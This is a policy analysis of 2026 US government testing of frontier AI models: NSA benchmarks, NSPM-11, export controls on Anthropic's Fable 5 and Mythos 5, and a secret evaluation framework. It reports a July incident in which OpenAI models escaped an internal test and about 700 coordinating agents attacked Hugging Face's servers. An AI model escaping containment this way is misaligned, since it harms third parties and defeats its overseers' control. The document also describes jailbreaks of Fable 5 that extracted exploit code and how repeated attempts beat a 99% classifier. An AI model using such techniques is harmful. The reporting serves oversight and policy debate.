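| 90 days, in the May draft | 16 July | 132 days |

These are maximums, so a developer could give the government two days and still meet the terms. A 90-day period would often begin before a model was finished. If Heron's training ended in August, officials would have to either examine an incomplete version in July or accept less time, unless the developer postponed the release.

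Bearman argued that longer access allows more thorough tests, and that outside evaluators have already struggled to reach firm conclusions in the time companies gave them. But delay harms security as well as business. The trusted partners are supposed to use the model to protect hospitals, banks and other infrastructure, and they can't begin until the government's turn is over. Under the May draft, they might have waited up to 60 days longer, and a rival developer, perhaps a foreign one, could have released a similar model in that time.

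BGR found only one other notable change. The draft had sent consultation straight to the director of NIST, while the signed order put Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick above the director in the chain. This gave Lutnick, but not CAISI, a formal place in the discussions. Sean Cooksey, a BGR managing director and former counsel to Vice President Vance, thought Sacks had won the fight over the delay but lost overall, because Trump had signed "practically the same document".

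### The case for the NSA, and against it

The best argument for the NSA is its secret knowledge of flaws and methods of attack. Senator Budd was writing to defend CAISI, but he called the NSA's "world-class cybersecurity expertise and resources" critical to assessing leading models. Biden's 2024 memorandum had already assigned the agency classified cyber testing, so the order expanded an existing role.

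The alternatives were weak in 2026. CISA has the closest civilian mission, but the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, noted that the administration had cut CISA's staff by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials. CISA had also had no Senate-confirmed leader since Trump took office, and the White House wanted to cut its budget by a further $700 million. CAISI had good people, including Paul Christiano, who had led model alignment work at OpenAI. But Transformer put CAISI's funding for the year at only about $15 million, including half of a two-year, $10 million loan.

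Critics of the benchmark objected mainly to its secrecy. Ropes & Gray pointed out that the NSA's criteria would never go through the public comment process usual for federal standards. Developers wouldn't know beforehand whether a model qualified. Brianna Rosen of IAPS thought that confidence in the system would depend on balancing security with transparency and congressional oversight. Bearman objected that the benchmarking process had no apparent role for independent evaluators, who could take on some of the work if government testers fell behind.

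The choice of the NSA is also awkward for other countries. A French or British developer that wanted its model assessed would have to submit it to an American signals-intelligence agency, and Ropes & Gray expected that this might raise national security concerns in the developer's own country. Those concerns are harder to dismiss because the NSA has an interest in using software flaws as well as fixing them. The arrangement could also push American and foreign developers into separate systems.

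Some officials complained to The Wall Street Journal, according to Gizmodo, that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. The complaint is only partly fair, because CAISI's published role was to lead unclassified evaluations, and a civilian office can't easily build a test from the NSA's secrets.

There is a strong case for having the NSA run the secret tests, but a weaker one for letting its director make the final decision on which models are covered. That decision also affects a company's business and helps determine who gets early access, and neither is a question about hacking. The NSA could have supplied the scores and left the decision to a civilian official cleared to read them.

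### The national security memorandum of 5 June

Trump signed a second document, the *National Security Presidential Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (NSPM-11), on 5 June, three days after the order (Office of the Federal Register, 2026). DiMolfetta (2026) reported on it in *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* on Monday 8 June.

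NSPM-11 "rescinds and replaces" National Security Memorandum-25, which Biden issued in October 2024, and its "associated guidance". This ended the presidential instruction that had made the Commerce Department's testers the main contact for developers. Trump addressed NSPM-11 to 15 officials, not including the Commerce Secretary.

Trump's memorandum, NSPM-11, also removed Biden's orders on nuclear, chemical and biological testing, and its public text has no equivalent. It mentions the Energy Department mainly in connection with applying AI to national security, securing AI and providing computing power. NNSA's testing of Claude began before Biden's memorandum and could continue without it. The classified annex, due by 3 September, may contain new testing orders, but outsiders can't check.

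Most of NSPM-11 is about getting AI to soldiers and intelligence officers faster. It directed agencies to make the most advanced frontier models available to national security staff "without delay", and to buy them from several companies rather than depend on one. Testing for this purpose has to show that a system works reliably and that an enemy can't tamper with it, which is a separate question from whether a criminal could use it to attack a bank.

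The NSA got several tasks, most of them due within 120 days, by 3 October:

- With the Defense and Energy Departments and the Director of National Intelligence, it had to form partnerships with willing companies to protect their most advanced AI from theft. These could include joint red-teaming, help with vetting staff and shared intelligence about threats. The NSA would work through its AI Security Center.
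- It had to help write a strategy for AI risk and a set of basic security practices for the national security agencies.
- The Defense Department, acting through the NSA's director, and the Director of National Intelligence had to submit standard methods for testing AI used in national security. The methods could be classified, and the memorandum provided for publication only "where appropriate".

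The memorandum also called for a plan for secure computing facilities, including a test range where agencies could try out AI for national security uses, if Congress provided the money. The plan was due by 3 September.

Another clause told agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, one of which is that no company should be able to switch off an AI system the military depends on. The administration was already in conflict with Anthropic, which it had designated a supply chain risk earlier in 2026 for refusing to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose". But agencies may waive this requirement for up to a year, and the memorandum lists "test and evaluation arrangements" among the possible reasons. The government can therefore keep testing a company's models even when it no longer wants to buy from that company.

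Allies appear only once, in a clause on foreign AI. Intelligence agencies had to study foreign AI that threatens the United States, and the State Department had to develop a strategy for sharing the findings with allies and partners "as appropriate". An ally might learn what American analysts think of a Chinese model this way, but the clause doesn't cover test results for American models.

### The reported halt to CAISI's publications

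The Wall Street Journal reported on 9 June that administration officials had told CAISI to stop publishing reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out the new order. According to Gizmodo's summary, the Journal relied on unnamed sources and identified National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as one of the officials responsible. CAISI would still evaluate models internally and work with other agencies. White House spokeswoman Liz Huston told the Journal that implementing the President's AI agenda was a "whole-of-government effort", which neither confirmed nor denied the story.

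Several later accounts that seem to support the report draw on it. Budd's letter of 26 June to Cairncross and the President's science adviser cites the Journal article as its source for the halt. In August, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, cited the same article and Transformer when he asked Lutnick to justify the restriction. In November, the Associated Press story carried by ABC News also reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research.

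The halt wasn't complete. On 17 July NIST published *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) on its website. CAISI judged GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, probably the most capable of its kind at its release. It rated the model's general ability on par with that of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released about six months earlier, and its hacking ability on par with that of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. The joint British and American report on Kimi K3 followed on 23 July.

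Both reports were mainly about Chinese models and give results for American ones only for comparison. For the Kimi K3 tests, the two institutes used American models with some safeguards disabled, so they still had the kind of privileged access that the companies had described in 2025. But the written findings mostly give averages for the leading American models without naming them. This pattern would fit either an instruction to stop reporting on American models in particular or a general pause that officials had relaxed by mid-July.

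Even the reports on Chinese models may have become narrower. Khanna complained that CAISI no longer published findings on propaganda and censorship in those models, although Trump's AI Action Plan had asked for such evaluations.

CAISI lost influence as well as its public voice. Transformer's two sources said it was still testing frontier models as before but had only a minor part in the administration's decisions about Anthropic's and OpenAI's models that summer. Chris Fall resigned as director in July after about three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over temporarily. Two former officials told the Associated Press in the autumn that the centre's leaders had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

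On 25 June, the House Science Committee advanced a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte to establish the centre in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Transformer reported that the bill would raise the centre's funding to $20 million and order a study of moving it out of NIST. The bill would not require developers to follow the centre's advice.

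### What civilian testers kept doing

NIST launched a new testing platform, the AI Technology Evaluation, on 27 July. NIST's Technology Test and Evaluation Division runs the platform, which does not replace CAISI's national security work. The first three tasks involve analysing images. Developers volunteer their models, and NIST tests them on data it keeps in a closed environment so that nobody can train a model on the answers. Each developer can then see how its model compares with others on the same questions. Anyone who accepts the rules can take part, which makes the platform far easier to join than the NSA's benchmark.

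The centre also continued its own research. In October Scale AI published DualChem, a benchmark of 600 chemistry questions developed with the centre on a subject the government had chosen. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that Scale tested roughly 30 frontier models, which generally got about half the questions right, and that the best scored 67%. The models usually answered even when they recognised that a question could have a harmful use. The centre also published draft guidance on measuring how much AI helps people with a task, which is open for comment until February 2027. The Associated Press's statement that the centre had stopped publishing research was therefore too broad, though it may be right about test results for individual models.

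By then the centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), the title NIST now uses. FedScoop called it "recently renamed" on 28 October. "Super intelligence", or SI, is Trump's preferred term for artificial intelligence, so the name doesn't mean the centre now studies only systems far beyond human ability. NIST still lists largely the same duties that Lutnick gave the centre in 2025.

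## The June 2026 export letter that cut off foreign users

Executive Order 14409 left developers free to release models without government permission. Ten days after Trump signed it, the Commerce Department used export controls to decide who could use two models that had already been released. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both run on the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards, which passed many cybersecurity and biology questions to an older model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for organisations that use its models to find and fix security flaws.

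At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Until further notice, the company needed a licence to export or transfer either model to any destination, or to any "foreign person" anywhere, according to a Bloomberg report carried in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order applied even to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company disobeyed. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

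Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available. Access then returned in stages.

| Period | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 9 to 12 June | The public, worldwide | Invited Glasswing partners |
| 12 to 26 June | No customers | No customers |
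| 26 to 30 June | No customers | Approved US organisations, including their foreign staff |
| From 1 July | The public, worldwide | Approved US organisations, with talks on adding others |

### The jailbreak behind the letter

The letter cited a risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia would get the models, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The letter didn't explain what had created that risk. Anthropic had to infer the reason from what officials told it. It wrote the same day, in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), that its understanding was that the government believed someone had found a way to jailbreak Fable 5.

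That someone was Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Its researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House before the letter went out. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), would neither confirm nor deny this at a House hearing in July. He said the decision was based on the department's evaluation of the risks, S&P Global (2026) reported.

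The two sides disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). He said that officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, that Anthropic refused, and that the export control was a last resort. A senior official told Fox Business that the company's "recklessness" had brought on the controls (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

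Anthropic replied that the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, which defenders do every day. In its own tests, weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, found the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tried could reproduce the exploit code. If Anthropic is right, the ban denied foreigners a capability they could already get from a Chinese model. S&P Global's account of Kessler's testimony contains no test results to compare with Anthropic's.

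The administration had better evidence available than the Amazon report. On 9 June, Xander Davies, who leads UK AISI's red team, wrote that his colleagues had made "substantial progress towards a universal jailbreak" of Fable 5. The Stack reports that Davies and a colleague got harmful answers to single questions within a few hours of access. After two more days, their method sometimes worked for multi-step attacks. Anthropic was correct to say three days later that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, but the British result makes that statement less reassuring. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 can find and exploit flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts, and only the safeguards stop Fable 5's users from doing the same. Nobody has shown that the British work influenced the letter.

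The US government had also tested Fable 5 before its release, and a person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the company had received the government's approval to deploy it. When lawmakers asked Kessler whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI as the part of the department that assesses models. But Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the original safeguards and the later ones and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic had good reason to advertise that result, but its account suggests that Commerce's own testers were less worried than the letter implied.

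### What Anthropic did to get the models back

After two weeks of almost daily talks, Lutnick sent a second letter on 26 June. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reports that it exempted a list of "trusted partners" and their foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic's own foreign staff were also exempt. The letter left the restrictions on Fable 5, the same model with more safeguards, in place, so a foreign engineer at Anthropic could work on Mythos 5 without a licence but not on Fable 5. Releasing the version with fewer safeguards first makes some sense if the government's main concern was who the users were, since the first approved organisations defend or operate critical infrastructure.

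Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day. By then it had trained a classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. A 99% block rate alone wouldn't stop a persistent attacker. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, someone who tried 100 times would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic says that what gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker, and it keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks.

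SC Media UK's *What US AI Restrictions Mean For UK Security Leaders* reported that Fable 5 returned with a system for verifying users' nationality. Anthropic's account mentions no such system.

Anthropic also promised the US government that when a new model significantly advances capabilities relevant to national security, chosen agencies will get "expanded early access" to the model and its safeguards, with Anthropic's engineers working alongside the testers. It will also provide computing power for government tests, report serious jailbreaks quickly, and show officials its threat reports before publication. Some of this continued existing work, and Anthropic doesn't describe it as a condition for lifting the controls. But Lutnick's second letter cited the company's commitment to work with the government on standards and releases, so the promises probably helped get the controls lifted.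 He also reserved the right to change the licence requirements later, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic's Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*.

Part of the dispute arose because there was no agreed way to measure how severe a jailbreak is. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners began drafting a standard. Anthropic's proposal scores a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it enables, how little work it needs and how easily others could find it. Based on Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's technique would score very low on the first criterion.

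### A licence rule for one company

BIS usually controls exports through published regulations that apply to every exporter. It can also privately send one company an "is-informed" letter, which says that a named item now needs a licence. The letter takes effect at once, without public notice or comment. Kessler told the House committee that the letter also doesn't need formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy Departments, which do review ordinary licence applications.

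The Commerce Department has often used these letters to block sales of chips or chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). The letter to Anthropic was far broader, covering everyone in the world except American citizens, permanent residents and organisations incorporated in the United States.

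Lutnick relied on two legal grounds. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, which an export control expert told Reuters the department had never used before. The other is a rule against helping military intelligence services in listed countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give that concern some factual basis, but it found no precedent for requiring a licence for every foreigner on those grounds. The government could argue that a company unable to check nationality can't tell a Russian officer from a Canadian lawyer, though that would more easily justify better checks on users than a ban that includes Canadians.

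The letter also applied to foreigners inside the United States, under the "deemed export" rule. Releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner there counts as an export to that person's home country. For example, if a company in California lets an Indian engineer study the design of a controlled machine, that is legally an export to India.

### Weights, answers and access

Whether any of this applies to a chatbot depends on what counts as the exported item. The weights are the easiest case, because they are the technology itself. The Biden administration put some model weights under export control in January 2025, but the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule. A control on weights would also affect almost no Claude users, because the weights stay on servers that Anthropic controls. It would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign researchers, and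 Rozenshtein points out that some of them might be needed to fix the problem that worried the government.

A model's answers can be exports too. The law defines technology as information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item, regardless of whether a person or a machine wrote it. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* reports that tested models from four leading American developers each answered straightforward questions with information that would probably fall under the export rules for military technology. The article argues that the developer would normally be the exporter, even if a user had tricked the model. But most answers contain no controlled information, and Lutnick's letter restricted the models themselves rather than particular answers.

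The dispute is therefore mainly about remote access. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, BIS told companies that using software remotely is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Those opinions were still on its website when the letter went out. A Fable 5 user sends text and gets text back without receiving the weights. In January 2026, the House had passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access. This suggests that its members thought existing law didn't cover it.

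The government's most promising reply is that access allows distillation, in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Access could then transfer some of the model's abilities without its weights. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* counters by comparing this to ordinary software. The deemed-export rule excludes compiled programs, even though a skilled engineer can reconstruct source code from them, so the possibility of extracting technology doesn't normally count as releasing it.

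Rozenshtein considered the legal framework plausible on its face, but he wrote before Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. Gizmodo reported that Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce Department adviser, read the text and thought it so badly drafted that it might not restrict chatbot access at all. Legion LegalTech, an American company whose developers in Canada had lost access to Fable 5, sued on 23 June. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, so a court may never decide the question.

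### Foreign testers and allied governments

No published part of the letter exempts foreign governments. UK AISI had tested Fable 5 before the ban and could keep what it had learned, but under the letter's terms it needed a licence to continue testing. American testers did not need a licence, and CAISI tested Anthropic's new classifier between 12 and 30 June, while the licence requirement for Fable 5 was still in force. There is no public account of a British test in that period, or of any application for a licence to run one.

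The barrier was temporary. Ticong's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that UK AISI did test Mythos 5, even though the US government had restricted that model to selected American organisations. The public record doesn't show whether this required an exemption. Unlike secret testing, though, the letter allowed the US government, for 18 days, to stop an ally from testing the two models at all, whatever secret knowledge the ally had.

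British Prime Minister Keir Starmer asked for an exemption for British people and companies. A Trump administration official told the New York Post that exempting any country, even a G7 ally, would be "completely illogical" (reposted in Awesome Capital's *Trump officials won't let G7 access Anthropic's most advanced AI models*, 2026). The official had a point if the danger was a flaw in Fable 5, since an attacker could also exploit it through a British account. The case against an exemption is much weaker for an allied government's testers, who are few, easy to identify and looking for such flaws in order to report them.

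Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney said nobody had done anything wrong, but that countries would be wrong not to diversify after seeing the danger of "overreliance on certain models" (Fortune, 2026). At the G7 summit in France from 15 to 17 June, leaders discussed a scheme to give trusted partners outside the United States access to advanced American models. French President Emmanuel Macron said he expected progress within weeks (Stargardter, *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*). One source said the partners could be countries or companies (Arab News, *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access to cutting-edge US AI models*).

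Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that the ban also shut out partner countries' cyber defenders. When Mythos 5 returned on 26 June, it went only to American organisations, and four days later Anthropic was still negotiating access for its international Glasswing partners. Chris McGuire, a former State Department and White House official, complained in *Emergency Pod* (Schneider, 2026) that Canadians couldn't use the models while loopholes allowed China to get the chips used to make such models.

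*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, contrasts the American approach with the European Union's AI Act, which gives EU officials published legal powers to demand access to general-purpose models and evaluate them. Those powers would be hard to use on a model that Washington had barred from leaving the United States. RUSI expects the episode to strengthen demands for home-grown AI, and reports that a group including BAE Systems and Thales UK plans a "fully sovereign" British frontier model.

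### Notice and trust

Anthropic didn't object to the government having the power to stop an unsafe release, but it wanted a law with a transparent process and technical evidence. It complained that officials had given it only verbal evidence of the jailbreak. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the administration to lift the ban. Four members of Congress from both parties wrote to Lutnick on 18 June. In their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), they asked whether he had given Anthropic a chance to fix the problem first, whether his department had tested rival models against the same standard, and what would end the restriction.

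The question about rivals matters because the administration was already fighting Anthropic over military uses of its models. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export control as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel the company. His reaction doesn't prove the letter was retaliation, and Amazon's report gave officials a separate reason to act. But outsiders can't tell whether the letter was a security decision or a punishment, because it was secret, went to only one company, and stated no standard. McGuire, who thought the administration faced a real security problem, still called its approach ad hoc and chaotic.

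The effects soon reached other developers. On the day of Lutnick's second letter, OpenAI announced that, at the administration's request, it would release GPT-5.6 first to a small group of government-approved partners, which it called a short-term step. In July, a congressman asked Kessler whether the government could compel the next developer to take part in the voluntary process in Trump's executive order. Kessler replied that BIS could restrict the spread of a model whose developer didn't follow that process, and that the companies now knew this. A developer that refuses to give the US government early access to a model therefore risks losing its foreign customers.

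## The unpublished testing framework, August to December 2026

Executive Order 14409 gave officials until 1 August 2026 to settle how developers would give the government early access to their most capable models. On 3 August a White House official confirmed to CBS News that the voluntary framework was final, but gave no details. The White House had decided not to publish the framework, although it wasn't classified. An unnamed official told Axios that this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The non-profit group Protect Democracy quoted the remark in its *Complaint* (2026) when it later sued for the text.

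Officials briefed selected companies on the framework in Washington the next day. Forlini reported in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) that Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic attended. Mitchell, in *SCOOP* (2026), also lists Google. Attending didn't commit a company to anything, and the White House hasn't said which developers agreed to take part.

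### What people who saw it told reporters

Nearly everything known about the framework's contents comes from unnamed people who were briefed on those meetings. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers closed models (those whose weights the developer doesn't release) that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. It doesn't clearly define either condition. The Wall Street Journal's *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) describes a narrower test, based on a model's scores on cybersecurity and hacking benchmarks.

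Axios's wording could cover a model that could help someone make a pathogen, while the Journal's would cover such a model only if it was also good at hacking. The order provides no benchmark for biology, so even under Axios's wording, officials would have to judge the model some other way.

"State of the art" is also a moving standard. If it means close to the best model of the day, a model that needed review in August could be exempt a year later because rivals had overtaken it, even if it was no safer. A fixed threshold would instead cover more companies each year. The order called for a threshold, and it's unclear how the framework's looser wording fits with it. Ramkumar's sources expected OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to fall within the definition, and thought Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceX might not.

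The framework exempts open-weight models. Mitchell's sources said that officials might add them later, but for now the framework has a clause that rules out restricting an open model after its release. This is odd from a security point of view, because a developer can withdraw a closed model, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, but can't recall weights that people have downloaded. Chinese developers, who make many of the best open models, were unlikely to volunteer anyway. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes a source who said that the framework relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces", and that "China doesn't care about that". The exemption also limits the framework to models that foreign governments can't download and test themselves.

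A company that takes part gives the government a model for up to 30 days. Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to public release. Testers would then see roughly what customers will get, but a developer would have little time to fix a serious problem without delaying its launch. The government would hold the model in a high-security environment and keep detailed logs of who used it. Axios describes the model as "stored", which suggests that the government receives a copy of the weights rather than an online connection, though the secure environment could also belong to the developer. None of these accounts mentions models with reduced safeguards.

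Axios also reports that "employees" would have limited access during the review, but does not specify whose employees. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026) takes this to mean the company's own staff. Such a limit would seriously burden a developer that uses its newest model for its own research. The rule may instead limit which government employees can use the model, which would fit the protections against insider risk that the order required.

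| Question | What public documents establish | What unnamed people told reporters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Which models does it cover? | Those above a classified threshold for hacking ability | Closed, state-of-the-art models with national security risks |
| Who has agreed to it? | Nothing | Several companies attended a briefing |
| What do companies hand over? | Access for up to 30 days, with protection for their secrets | Nearly finished models, held securely with logged access |
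| Who reviews the model? | The NSA director decides whether it is covered | Officials from several parts of the administration |
| Who else gets it early? | "Trusted partners" chosen by the developer and the government | No names or criteria |
| What follows a poor result? | No mandatory licence | Nothing |

The last question matters most to a developer, and earlier cases are the only guide to the answer. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 generally on 9 July, 13 days after the limited launch that officials had asked for. Nobody has published the reviewers' findings, so it isn't clear whether the delay followed a bad result or just gave officials time to review the model. Google also gave the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before releasing it in July, and there was no public dispute.

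### The suit for the records

Protect Democracy, which campaigns against authoritarian government in the United States, requested the framework on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act. It sent nearly identical requests to the Treasury, the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) and the Bureau of Industry and Security, which had handled the export controls on Anthropic. The group asked for the framework's text, the names of the companies taking part or under consideration, and the legal authority for the arrangement. It also asked for the same information about GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse for software flaws that the White House had set up in July under another part of the order.

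The group argued that the order classifies only the benchmarking process, so there is no reason to classify the rules for submitting a model or choosing partners. It didn't ask for the classified benchmark or its threshold.

The National Cyber Director's office replied on 17 August that it would need more than 20 days, and OSTP asked Protect Democracy to resend its request by a different route. The Treasury and the Bureau of Industry and Security didn't reply in time. On 1 September the group sued all four in the federal district court in Washington. It asked the court to order a search by 15 September and the release of the records by 30 September, along with a list justifying anything withheld.

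OSTP sent a first batch of 132 pages within two weeks but had blacked out nearly everything in them. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and commentator, received the pages from the group and described them in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). The pages show that OSTP's director, Michael Kratsios, and the US chief technology officer, Ethan Klein, took part in the discussions, but don't reveal the framework's terms, members or legal basis.

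The redacted material isn't necessarily classified, because the Act also lets agencies withhold internal deliberations and companies' commercial secrets. Agencies have a weaker case for withholding a policy once they have adopted it, so the government could benefit in court from describing the framework as unfinished. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, filed his own request and told Mitchell that final agency decisions are "textbook public records". Protect Democracy's lead counsel, Deana El-Mallawany, told Marcus she expected to agree on a schedule for further releases very soon.

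Outside the courts, more than two dozen organisations from the left and the right signed a letter in September asking the White House to release the framework, Semafor reported. The text was still secret on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an article in the legal publication Lawfare, discussed what outsiders didn't know about it. Whether it stayed secret after that date is less clear.

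### Which parts need to be secret

Defenders of the secrecy gave Mitchell two reasons for it, national security and the fact that the framework will keep changing.

The security argument for keeping the benchmark secret is convincing. A hostile state would learn from a published threshold which hacking skills worry US officials, and therefore something about which attacks US networks can't withstand. Publishing the questions could also expose the NSA's methods, and a developer that wanted to avoid review could train its model to fail the published tasks.

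Developers may be able to work out roughly where the threshold falls, because the order lets them ask whether a model is covered. A company with seven versions of a model, ranked by hacking ability, could ask about the middle version first, then about the middle of whichever half remained. If officials answered every question honestly, three answers would show where the threshold falls among the seven. Officials could refuse to answer so many questions, but each answer they give narrows the range. Secrecy therefore hides the threshold from the public and foreign governments more reliably than from the companies whose models the NSA is assessing.

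Hiding the procedure is much harder to defend. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, told Mitchell that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark but "no good reason to hide how the program works". Officials could publish a version without the details that need protection, such as where they keep a model and how they guard it. Staff at several competing companies have already heard the terms. Officials also don't need to wait for a permanent version, since agencies regularly publish dated drafts and revise them.

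Protect Democracy also argued that secrecy harms safety research, citing a July incident in which OpenAI models escaped from an internal test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 26 August OpenAI published a 37-page report on the attack. The evaluators METR and Redwood Research published their own analysis the same day, finding that about 1,200 AI agents had coordinated on a message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Independent researchers could use those reports to look for the same failure in other models, but they couldn't find out whether the government was testing for it.

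OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during the company's own testing. If developers follow the advice to submit nearly finished models, officials will first see a model after much of the developer's testing is over. The government's review could still catch a dangerous product before customers get it, but it would come too late to prevent an accident like this one.

### Whether a voluntary scheme has become a licence

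Adam Conner, who wrote the Lawfare article, is vice president for technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank. He set out his main argument in August in the center's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He wrote that the administration's steps together amounted to a licensing system, although no single step created one. The administration had pulled Anthropic's models from the market, decided when OpenAI could launch GPT-5.6, and then adopted secret rules for the models that followed.

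A licence normally means that a company needs permission before acting and faces a penalty if it goes ahead without it. The order expressly rules out creating such a requirement. But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, introduced the limited launch of GPT-5.6 with the words "Bad news", and Axios later reported that the administration had approved a broad release. Conner argues that the export controls on Anthropic served as the threat of a penalty. Industry executives told the Journal that bypassing the review would be risky, particularly if safety concerns emerged afterwards. Ramkumar also reports that OpenAI delayed its next group of models while officials finished the framework.

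Conner's political opponents made the same argument before he did. On 26 June, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the order a de facto involuntary system of advance approval and said events had proved this right.

The argument holds for the two or three companies with the strongest closed models, but much less for everyone else. A company needs no approval if it publishes its weights or if its models are well behind the best. No developer is publicly known to have suffered for refusing a review. Anthropic, the company that officials did punish, had given the government Fable 5 to test before releasing it.

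Anthropic's experience suggests that government testing is, in one respect, worse than a licence. A licensed company can usually point to a standard it has met, and can appeal if officials change their minds. The Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 three days after its release, even though the government had reportedly approved the model. The unpublished framework might offer more protection, but a company outside the process cannot find out whether it does.

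Conner imagines the White House secretly choosing the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and leaving out its Democratic counterpart, or holding up one company's model while approving one from a rival in which the President's family has invested. He offers no evidence that either has happened, but he argues that outsiders couldn't detect such abuse, and that the administration's long fight with Anthropic makes it hard to rely on trust. He accepts that the action against Anthropic's models may have been legitimate, and that a president may need the power to temporarily restrict a dangerous model.

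For foreign governments, the argument about licensing is also about access to American models. If companies need Washington's informal approval for a launch, they will probably want it before giving an unreleased model to another country's testers. The August reports left open whether a foreign government could be a trusted partner. The European Union declined to comment and Britain didn't respond to reporters, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). In October, Conner still listed as an open question whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

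### Outside assessors and published criteria

Mingyan Liu, writing for the Federation of American Scientists in October, objected that the NSA would be checking its own work. On Liu's reading, the order lets the agency's director both set the standard for covered models and decide which models meet it, with nobody outside the agency qualified to catch a mistake. The order can also be read as giving the Treasury and CISA a share in setting the threshold, but neither can match the NSA's knowledge of hacking, so in practice they would probably defer to it.

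Liu's first remedy is to bring in federally funded research and development centres, non-profit laboratories that work almost entirely for the government under long-term contracts. Liu suggests four with experience of AI and cybersecurity: MITRE's national security centre, the Institute for Defense Analyses' computing centre, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. The Defense Department would choose the assessors, and cleared officials would still make the final decision. The government already approves cloud services in a similar way, with outside assessors examining a service before an agency authorises it.

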